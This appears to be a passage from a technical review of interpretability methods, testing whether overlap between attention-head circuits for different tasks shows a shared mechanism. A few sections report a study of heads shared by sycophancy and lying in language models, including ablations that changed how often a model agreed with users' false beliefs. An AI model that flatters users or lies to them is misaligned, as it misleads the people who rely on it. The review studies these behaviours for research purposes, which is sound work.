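Ablating the EAP-IG component circuits clearly hurt performance, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, this gap averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Mean ablation, used as a check, led to the same conclusions.

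Part of this result follows from the overlap itself. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for indirect objects and true-or-false expressions were identical, so ablating one was the same as ablating the other. Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because two tasks' circuits shared only about half of their components. The average gap there was still −0.6 points.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they described each task less well. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit included a median of 4% of the neurons selected on a single prompt, compared with 89% of the components. For example, different addition problems depended on largely different neurons.

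Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, keeping only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. Ablating the shared part hurt performance the most on every task except addition. Ablating a task's exclusive part usually hurt the other tasks about as much as its own, or more. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise or too few to support the task by themselves.

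Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed, on average across the models, 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Its circuit also shared many components with the others, so someone who looked only at the overlap would have missed the components that mattered most for addition.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani think these MLP blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form, although they didn't test this. They recorded where the three heads attended from the last token of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

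One of the three, head 4.10, put 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text and 10% on the body of the prompt. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. The sink doesn't explain why the head is in the circuits, although the head looks like one that matters on every task without explaining any of them. The first token can't attend to later ones, so its vector is the same on every prompt, and what the head copies from it is nearly constant. EAP-IG gives a constant output no score. Head 4.10's score must therefore come from the rest of its attention, or from earlier positions that Li and Subramani didn't examine. Mean ablation would also give a constant output no score, although zero ablation could give it one.

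The other two heads attended to relevant parts of the prompt. Head 15.18 put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It put 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task. Head 9.21 divided its attention between the first token and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.

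### What changes when only heads count

Overlap should be lower when only heads are compared, because this leaves out the MLP blocks that make up most of the shared core. Li and Subramani's published averages allow a rough estimate for addition in Llama-3.2-3B. The addition circuit has all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 heads, while the other tasks' circuits average about 18 blocks and 40 heads. Because the addition circuit includes every block, it shares all of those 18. It shares 26 components with another task on average, which leaves seven or eight shared heads.

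The Jaccard index is 0.29 for all components but about 0.12 for heads alone. For Qwen3-4B, it falls from 0.33 to about 0.15. Random sets of heads would have an index of about 0.03 in either model. Leaving out the MLP blocks removes more than half of the apparent similarity, but unrelated tasks still share several times as many heads as they would by chance.

It is an open question whether those heads are specific to a task, because Li and Subramani never ablated only the heads of one circuit and measured the damage to another task. The RelP circuits are the closest to such a test, since heads made up between 47% and 82% of them in Llama-3.2-3B. Their specificity gap was just 0.1 points, but ablating them did only 7% more damage than ablating random components. A set that does so little more damage than a random one is unlikely to be specific to a task, so the small gap is almost no evidence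 about well-chosen heads.

Li and Subramani's result is therefore a strong reason for caution when circuits include MLP blocks and a weaker one when they contain only heads. Researchers comparing only heads can check for the problem by including a few tasks unrelated to the pair being compared. If a head is also important for those tasks, its presence in both sets is poor evidence of a mechanism particular to the pair.

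### A shared answer format

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a sum is correct in one task and whether a sentence is grammatical in another. Earlier parts of the model could reach the two decisions in completely different ways, and the same late heads could turn either decision into a word. Mean ablation would identify these heads as important for both tasks, because their output depends on which answer is right.

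The multiple-choice tasks in Li and Subramani's study may be an example of this. Finding a colour in a passage has little in common with answering a science question, but both tasks end with the letter of an option. Under RelP, their component circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.46 and 0.86, among the highest for any pair of tasks. The corrupted prompts put the options in a different order, so components that track the correct letter tended to score higher.

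Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, encountered the same ambiguity in a study of attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C in varying proportions and measured how the proportions shifted its preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They then searched for a small set of heads that accounted for this shift, both by zeroing head outputs and by replacing them with their averages over prompts with the opposite proportions.

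Next, they tested eight heads from the yes/no version on ordinary language. Each new prompt contained 16 reports about two opposite states, such as an item being open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. "The item is not closed" counted as support for "open". Each state word appeared eight times in every prompt, so the model couldn't answer by counting words.

The model got 77% of these questions right. Ablating the eight heads chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating eight heads chosen using the language prompts lowered it by 15.2 points. The heads chosen on symbols therefore also affected the language task.

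The shared heads may weigh the evidence from both symbols and reports, or they may only produce the answer, since both tasks ended in "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say that they can't distinguish these possibilities. Their search also favoured heads that produce the answer, because it began with the half of the model's heads that most directly affected the choice between the two words and changed their outputs only at the last position in the prompt.

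In another experiment, they kept the symbols the same and changed only the answer words. They compared the heads selected for the original pair, "various" and "successful", with those selected for other pairs.

| New answer words | Jaccard index with the original heads | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by heads selected for the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
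| A / B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat / dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

The evidence was identical in all these cases, yet the overlap fell to 0.24 when the answers became "cat" and "dog". Two different tasks with the same answer words could easily have a higher overlap. But ablating the original heads still removed 38% of the effect for "cat" and "dog", while ablating random heads removed at most 8%. At least some of the selected heads probably carry information about the evidence that isn't tied to particular words.

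Overlap can reflect the format of the prompt as well as the format of the answer. When Li and Subramani repeated their analysis of Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features, ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. They concluded that the recurring features represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name varied between prompts. Two tasks with similar templates could therefore overlap just because they share template features.

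### One head with several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the same head can do different jobs on different tasks. In GPT-2 small, head 10.2 helps repeat a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. When they ablated each head in layer 10, head 10.2 had the largest effect on the model's loss on both tasks. A Jaccard index would count the head as shared, although copying a digit and predicting plausible characters in an address are different operations.

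To estimate how common this is, they looked at the ten features most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs. This estimate depends on human judgement about which features belong together. Someone who counted copying any earlier token as one job would probably find fewer heads with several jobs than someone who separated copying names from copying digits.

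Given the 90% figure, a researcher can't assume without checking that a shared head has only one job. But a head with several jobs can still do the same one on both tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of shared heads are misleading.

*Successor Heads* describes another case, in which a head that continues ordered sequences also completes acronyms, for example by predicting "AP" after "access points (". The two jobs can lead to different predictions on the same prompt. After "the First Limited Corporation", continuing the sequence would give "Second" and completing the acronym would give "FLC". Ablating the head removes its contribution to both jobs, so the result doesn't show which one mattered, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes.

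### The same heads, connected differently

Suppose an early head marks a repeated word on two tasks, and a late head copies a word into the answer on both. On task A, the mark determines where the late head attends. On task B, an MLP block reads the mark, and the late head's attention doesn't depend on it. The two sets contain the same two heads, so the Jaccard index is 1, but changing the mark would redirect the late head only on task A.

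Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show that one model can do the same task with very different sets of connections. They searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and the model gave the right answer every time with either one. The sets shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections.

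GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so two sets of more than 1,100 connections very likely run through many of the same components. Comparing only the components would make the two solutions look much more alike than they are. However, the second search deliberately avoided the first solution, so it shows that differently connected solutions exist, but not how often a model uses them for different tasks.

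*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares real tasks by both components and connections. A task about word categories shared many components with two tasks about countries and capitals. When the comparison used connections, overlap was noticeably higher between the two capital tasks and among several versions of the later-year task than for other pairs, whose Jaccard index was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Comparing connections therefore distinguished some tasks that looked similar when compared by components.

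A difference between head overlap and connection overlap doesn't always mean that the wiring differs. Sheng and Fu also found much higher overlap for heads than for groups of connections, but the high head overlap disappeared when they broke ties at random.

Two circuits with fairly high overlap can still differ in something essential. The circuits that Mondorf and colleagues found for reversing, swapping and shifting strings were among their most similar, yet they did worse than the others on tasks other than their own. The parts they don't share may include steps that a task needs, and neither the Jaccard index nor the overlap coefficient gives those steps extra weight.

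### Reuse as a finding

Li and Subramani consider the reply that high overlap may reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method. Training could lead a model to develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and use them for many tasks. Head 15.18 in Llama-3.2-3B is a possible example, since it attends to digits, logical values or names depending on the task. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake, and we should expect their specificity gap to be near zero.

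Some evidence suggests that overlap can reflect a useful kind of reuse. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They used an approximation to activation patching to find the 1% of MLP units that mattered most in each format. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005.

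| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their digit circuits also did better in English. Stronger models could have more overlap for some other reason, but the pattern also held for individual problems within most models, where correct answers tended to come with greater use of the digit circuit. Answers were almost always wrong when a model hardly used that circuit, and more likely but far from certain to be right when it did use it.

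This is good evidence that the overlap is related to something the models need for arithmetic, but it doesn't identify what that is. De Varda and colleagues say they can measure whether two formats use the same units but can't infer what those units compute. Their units are parts of MLP blocks, so the result may not apply to attention heads.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that, across pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' components had a correlation of 0.86 with how well each circuit worked on the other task. For overlap between their connections, the correlation was 0.83. Rai and colleagues found almost no such relationship among variants of a single task. The two results may be compatible, since overlap could separate closely related tasks from unrelated ones but still be too coarse to predict which variants of one task a circuit will handle.

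To show that a head is a general-purpose part, a researcher would need to say what operation it performs and predict which tasks should need it and which shouldn't. Finding the head in many important-head sets isn't enough, because it would also appear in them if it did a different job on each task. Its outputs should carry the same kind of information across tasks, and changing them should have the effect that the proposed operation predicts. Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task is persuasive because it worked by making heads do on colours what they already did on names.

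*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes some of these requirements in its definition of a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying. A head must rank near the top on both tasks when their prompts have no content in common. The vectors it writes on the two tasks must also be more similar in direction than expected by chance, and patching must confirm that the head affects the model's behaviour. In the largest models, the shared heads were sufficient to produce the effect but not uniquely necessary for it. This supports the claim that both behaviours can use these heads, but the model may also have other ways to produce them.

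## Does low overlap show that two tasks use different mechanisms?

A model can use different heads to run the same algorithm on two tasks. A Jaccard index near zero therefore shows that different heads matter most for each task, but not that those heads perform different functions.

### Two pairs of heads, one algorithm

Suppose each prompt lists two items and then asks for one of them. The items are names in task A and numbers in task B, and the model solves both tasks in the same two steps. A pointer head writes +1 if the answer came first in the list and −1 if it came second. A copier head then reads that sign and raises the logit of the item in that position by 3. Heads 1 and 2 do this for names, and heads 3 and 4 do it for numbers.

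The answer comes first in half the prompts, so each pointer's average output is 0. Replacing a pointer's output with that average removes the copier's information about which item to copy, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0. Replacing the copier's output with its own average also reduces the difference to 0.

| Head | Job | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points to the answer's place in the list | 3 | 0 |
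| 2 | Copies the item in that place | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Points to the answer's place in the list | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Copies the item in that place | 0 | 3 |

The important-head sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the Jaccard index is 0. But if task B instead asked for the larger number, and heads 3 and 4 found it by comparing the two numbers, every score in the table could be the same. The index would be 0 whether or not the two tasks used the same algorithm.

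Researchers can distinguish these cases by swapping signals between the tasks. They could record head 3's output on a number prompt whose answer came first, then insert it in place of head 1's output on a name prompt whose answer came second. If head 2 then copies the first name, heads 1 and 3 send the same signal in the same form. Without such a test, a result like the zero overlap in GPT-2 XL is compatible with either account.

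### Behaviour doesn't determine one circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues examined this problem by training networks on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could fit more than one interpretation. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. GPT-2 is a larger example, since it could identify indirect objects with either of the two nearly separate sets of connections in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

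Low overlap can be particularly misleading when a method searches for one small circuit per task, because a slight difference between the prompts can change which of several adequate circuits it finds. Ranking heads by single ablations avoids choosing among circuits, but it can still miss heads that compensate for each other when one is ablated.

### Exchanging heads between two operations

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared two operations within one kind of prompt. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, gives an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asks what Box 1 contains. The right answer includes an object from the description and the object the instruction added. They used path patching in CodeLlama-13B to trace one circuit for each object. Both circuits have four groups of heads, which pass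 information from group D to group A.

| Group | Job | Heads for the described object | Heads for the added object | Head overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Links the object to its box where the prompt mentions them together | 10 | 21 | Minimal |
| C | Looks back from the box number in the question to its earlier mention | 25 | 40 | Minimal |
| B | Tells group A where the object stands in the prompt | 26 | 20 | Some |
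| A | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 45 | 37 | Highest of the four |

Tang and colleagues measured the overlap with the overlap coefficient, which suits groups of such different sizes.

They then tested whether the groups could replace each other, using leave-one-out patching:

1. Start with the circuit for the described object.
2. Take out one group, such as group D, and put in the same group from the circuit for the added object.
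3. Mean-ablate every head outside this altered circuit.
4. Count how often the described object is one of the model's two most likely next words.

They repeated this for each group and in both directions, using 100 prompts for which the intact model had produced a correct first word. If the substituted heads couldn't perform the same function, the model should fail to get from the object to the answer.

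Group D held up best of the four groups under the exchange, even though its versions in the two circuits share very few heads. Tang and colleagues conclude that both sets of heads bind objects to boxes, one set in the description and the other in the instruction. They also found that information passes between groups B and A in the same form in both circuits. The directions in the residual stream that carried the described object's position carried the added object's position equally well, and vice versa.

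Results were more mixed in Gemma-2-2B, where groups C and D both had little head overlap but only group D's heads were interchangeable. This is the study's clearest evidence that low overlap can't show whether two tasks use different mechanisms.

A successful exchange needs to be compared with leaving the group empty. If the circuit worked just as well without any group D heads, the exchange would show only that the group wasn't needed. The substituted heads may have been missing from the original circuit because their effect there was too small to reach the cut-off, or they may have started doing the same job only once the usual heads were gone. The circuits also cover only the first word of the answer. CodeLlama-13B gave a correct first word 91% of the time but the complete answer only about 19% of the time, because it rarely listed both objects.

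The exchange test comes from *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which compares how vision-language models handle the same task in text and in images. Low overlap is less surprising in that setting because words and images enter the model in different forms and at different positions. The model might need different heads to read them even if the later steps are the same. Exchanging one group at a time can locate the difference, which a single Jaccard index for the whole circuit can't.

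### One copying task, many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to supply the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they appeared in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

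For each condition, they drew three separate samples of words and found a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from an altered prompt barely changes the model's output. The Jaccard indices therefore measure overlap between sets of connections rather than sets of heads.

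| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands had a Jaccard index of 0.366, but two circuits for the same band had an index of only 0.385. Most of the disagreement appeared even when the frequency band stayed the same, so the low index between bands doesn't by itself show that the model copies rare and common words differently. Word frequency did affect which connections ACDC selected, since the gap between the two indices was reliably above zero in every model.

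The circuits also worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own, though transfer was weaker in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92% of the time on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were right only 72% of the time on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. A researcher who had tested only the common-word circuits on rarer words might have concluded that the mechanisms differed.

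They then tested the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition, which are the best candidates for specialised machinery. They added each condition's unique connections to the core shared by all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. The candidate connections therefore helped with words of any frequency.

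The support is weaker under mean ablation. The advantage on the circuit's own condition wasn't statistically significant in any model, but the core almost stopped working in the three largest models, which left little to measure. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 14 points on their own condition and 9 on the others, which doesn't rule out some specialisation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. These figures are less informative than they seem because they come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model. The residual stream there may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed regardless of how the model had found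 it.

A smaller set of experiments on subject–verb agreement gave broadly similar results. Circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own frequency band than on others, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

Circuits may appear to transfer too easily because ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once. A circuit could transfer even if the model used its connections at different positions for rare and common words. The study also varied the words within a task rather than the task itself, so it shows how low the Jaccard index can fall without a clear difference in mechanism, but not how often that explains a low index between two tasks.

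### Checkpoints and separately trained models

Within one model, a head label refers to the same head in both tasks, but labels are arbitrary between separately trained models. If we shuffle the 12 heads within each layer of GPT-2 small, moving all of each head's weights with it, the model's predictions don't change.

Suppose a task has ten important heads, with one, two, three and four of them in four different layers. If the head labels are randomly shuffled within each layer, the old and new sets of labels share 2.5 heads on average, the same as layer-matched random sets. That gives a Jaccard index of about 0.14 between two copies of the same model doing the same task. Low overlap between separately trained models, such as the two that Sheng and Fu compared, is therefore almost no evidence of different mechanisms. Researchers have to match the heads by what they do before measuring overlap.

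Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during one training run, fall between these cases. A head keeps its label throughout, but its weights change, so its function can change too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, 5.9, also stopped acting as one, while head 11.0 took on more of the successor behaviour. Performance on the related tasks remained stable.

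Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps to check whether the algorithm had also changed. They used path patching to measure how much of each step's effect came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

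This measure groups heads by function, so one mover head can replace another without changing the result. That makes it a much better test of whether an algorithm persists than the overlap between two lists of heads. It could still miss finer changes in what the heads do, and Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm in detail for only one simple task. They also found a small difference between model sizes, with duplicate-token heads in the larger models' circuits but not in Pythia-160M's.

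*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) suggests that the important heads can change even when a model's weights don't. Bektursun took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, containing 192 heads, froze their weights, and trained small layers before and after them to perform tasks on patterns of bits. In one task, retrieving a stored pattern, zero-ablating head 27.2 raised the error rate by 0.097, more than ablating any other head did. In a later test, ablating that head and three others together raised the error rate only from 0.05 to 0.07 (guessing would give 0.50).

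Bektursun infers that newly trained versions of the outer layers can use different heads for the same job. This is plausible, but it rests on one ablation result rather than a comparison of two complete rankings, and some heads may compensate when others are ablated. On the other three tasks, ablating the same four heads raised the error rate from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47, so those tasks still depended heavily on them.

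### When low overlap is informative

Low overlap is informative only if it falls well below each task's split-half overlap. The heads that appear in only one circuit should also have very different ranks in the two tasks, rather than falling just on either side of the cut-off.

The next step is to test for redundancy by ablating task A's whole set of heads and rescoring the remaining heads on task A. If task B's heads become important, the model can use them for both tasks, and the original rankings showed only which heads it normally depends on.

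Finally, exchanging the heads between the two tasks should fail in both directions, while exchanging sets from two halves of the same task should succeed. Unless the same-task exchange succeeds, the cross-task exchange might have failed only because the procedure damages the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case that meets most of these conditions. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired the memorised rule but not copying.

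| Comparison in the six models | Jaccard index | Accuracy when circuits are exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | About 100% |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 58% |

The low index was good evidence here because the circuits for each rule were stable and the exchange failed. The score of 58% is close to chance, since the metric compares only the two rules' answers. But Bayat Makou and colleagues included only models that showed a clear separation in the ablation test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect clearly separate mechanisms, but not that it would detect mechanisms that differ in only one step.

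The result of an exchange also depends on whether the researcher exchanges heads or connections. Keeping a head keeps all its outgoing connections, including ones that the circuit-finding method didn't select. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring those extra connections raised the accuracy of the copying task's common core by 85 percentage points. Exchanging heads is therefore a more lenient test than exchanging connections, so a failure is stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ, and a success is weaker evidence that they match.

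Even a failed exchange doesn't prove that two tasks use different algorithms. In the example with names and numbers, head 3 could do the same job as head 1 but write its signal in a direction that head 2 doesn't read. Inserting head 3's output into the names task would then have no effect, even though the model points to an item and copies it in both tasks. The failure would show that the heads aren't interchangeable, but that may only reflect a difference in how the model carries out the same algorithm.

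## Which further tests can show a shared mechanism?

Head overlap alone can't show whether the shared heads do the same jobs on both tasks or feed into one another in the same way. The first test below checks whether the shared heads, as a group, matter to both tasks, and the last checks whether results on one task predict results on the other. The later tests generally take more work, but they rule out more alternatives to a shared mechanism.

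### Ablating only the shared heads

The simplest follow-up is to mean-ablate all the heads important to both tasks and measure the damage to each task. The researcher then repeats this with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer and include none of either task's important heads. If ablating the shared heads damages one of the tasks no more than ablating random heads does, that is evidence against a shared mechanism. Equal damage to an unrelated task, indicated by a specificity gap near zero, is also evidence against one.

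This comparison needs more than one random set of heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) used ten for each test, across four tasks and three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Xu picked groups of five heads by where they attended, mean-ablated each group, and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each of the last two columns below compares the selected heads with the random ones.

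| Heads, task and model | Selected heads | Random heads, mean ± standard deviation | Ratio | Standard deviations from the random mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover pattern, indirect objects, OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Inhibition pattern, indirect objects, Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Mover pattern, indirect objects, OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Successor pattern, ordered sequences, OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

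The ratio makes the first result look much stronger than the second only because the random heads in the first case happened to average close to zero. Measured in standard deviations, the second result is slightly clearer. In the last row, all five selected heads are in the model's first layer, where removing almost any five heads is destructive. Layer-matched random sets are a poor control there because even a task-specific group can barely stand out from them.

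Random heads can also be too weak a control if their outputs are smaller than those of the shared heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* checks for this by also testing random heads with output weights of the same size as the shared heads'. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the 24 heads shared by sycophancy and lying changed the logit difference by 0.45. Zeroing ordinary random heads changed it by 0.01, and zeroing size-matched ones changed it by 0.31. The shared heads' effect was therefore 45 times that of ordinary random heads but only 1.5 times that of size-matched ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads' effect was 27 times that of size-matched heads.

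The two tasks in that paper are closely related. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the lying prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. The paper ranks heads by how much their average output differs between true and false versions of the prompts, rather than by ablation. Across 12 models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the other, while chance would give about one shared head. In Gemma-2-2B, the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads. With a second task that involved no judgement of correctness, the number fell to five.

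Setting the shared heads' outputs to zero raised the rate at which Gemma-2-2B agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The paper concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. That may be right, but it also means the test failed for one of the two tasks, and the high overlap alone would have been misleading.

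One could defend the claim of sharing by arguing that other heads might supply the same information about truth when the shared ones are missing, or that accuracy might hide a smaller effect. For example, Xu found that ablating the inhibition-pattern heads in OLMoE left accuracy on indirect objects almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Backups are a bigger problem in large models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports two tests of the shared heads on sycophancy. The first inserts the heads' outputs from prompts with correct answers into prompts with wrong answers, and the second mean-ablates the heads.

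| Model | Effect restored by inserting shared heads | Same, random heads | Effect lost by mean-ablating shared heads | Same, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

The paper describes the shared heads in the 70-billion-parameter models as sufficient but not uniquely necessary, and attributes this to redundancy. "Sufficient" is a strong word for heads that restore 13% of an effect, since most of the effect must come from elsewhere or need other heads as well. If the heads are redundant, ablating them should also cause almost no loss, which fits Llama-3.1-70B better than the −20.1% in Llama-3.3-70B. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to reject a shared mechanism in a large model just because ablating the shared heads does little damage.

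### Ablating only the unshared heads

The reverse test keeps the shared heads and ablates the rest of one task's set. If performance on that task barely drops, most of the damage from ablating its full set came from the shared heads. If performance drops sharply, the task depends on heads outside the other task's set, which is evidence against a fully shared mechanism.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* uses this method, called ablation with exclusion, to separate two types of head rather than two tasks. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models to find which help a model learn a new task from ten solved examples. The top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But heads near the top of one ranking were usually at around the 90th to 95th percentile of the other.

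Mean-ablating the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. A second test skipped any induction heads that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads and ablated the next induction heads in the ranking instead. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy only about as much as random ablation. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the induction heads' apparent importance had therefore come from heads that were also function-vector heads.

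The conclusion depended on the metric. Earlier research had measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

When two tasks are compared, excluding the shared heads from ablation can make the unshared heads look unimportant for two reasons. The shared heads remain active and may compensate for the ablated ones. Also, if the researcher replaces the shared heads with lower-ranked ones to keep the ablated set the same size, as in that study, the replacements will tend to be weaker. Comparing against random sets of the same size helps with the second problem but not the first.

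Sheng and Fu provide a clear case in which the unshared components mattered. They compared circuits for proofs that combine several logical rules with circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model, they ablated the components that appeared only in the circuit for a combined proof. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The components were attention channels and neurons rather than whole heads, but two tasks could also share most of their heads and still differ in the few that combine the steps.

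### Running one task on the other's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well task A's circuit can do task B. The researcher keeps A's circuit, ablates everything else, and runs the model on B's prompts. One way to put the result on a common scale is

$$F_{A \to B} = \frac{m_B(C_A) - m_B(\varnothing)}{m_B(M) - m_B(\varnothing)},$$

where $m_B(C_A)$ is the score on task B with only A's circuit intact, $m_B(M)$ is the full model's score, and $m_B(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. If B's own circuit scores well but A's scores no better than a random circuit of the same size, then A's circuit is missing something that B needs.

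Unlike the Jaccard index, the measure depends on direction, so task A's circuit may do well on task B even though B's circuit does badly on A. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argued in 2024 for looking beyond overlap, and Sheng and Fu credit it with showing that circuits can overlap highly yet differ in faithfulness. Circuit size can also make the results misleading, since a large circuit may transfer well mainly because it contains much of the model.

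Mondorf and colleagues tested transfer among ten string-editing operations, using circuits made of individual activations. The table gives the share of strings that each circuit edited without errors. Echo writes the last symbol twice, repeat writes the whole string twice, and swap exchanges the first and last symbols. Append and prepend join two strings in opposite orders.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task |
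|---|---|---|---|
| Append, prepend | 0.46 | 0% | 64% |
| Reverse, swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |

The repeat and copy circuits have the lowest overlap of any pair but the best transfer in the table. The repeat circuit can copy a string, presumably because repeating involves copying, but the copy circuit can't repeat one. The reverse and swap circuits overlap much more, yet neither can reliably do the other's task. The prepend circuit also shows the effect of size. It is the largest of the ten, with 39% of the activations, and gets between 41% and 88% on the three other operations that take two strings.

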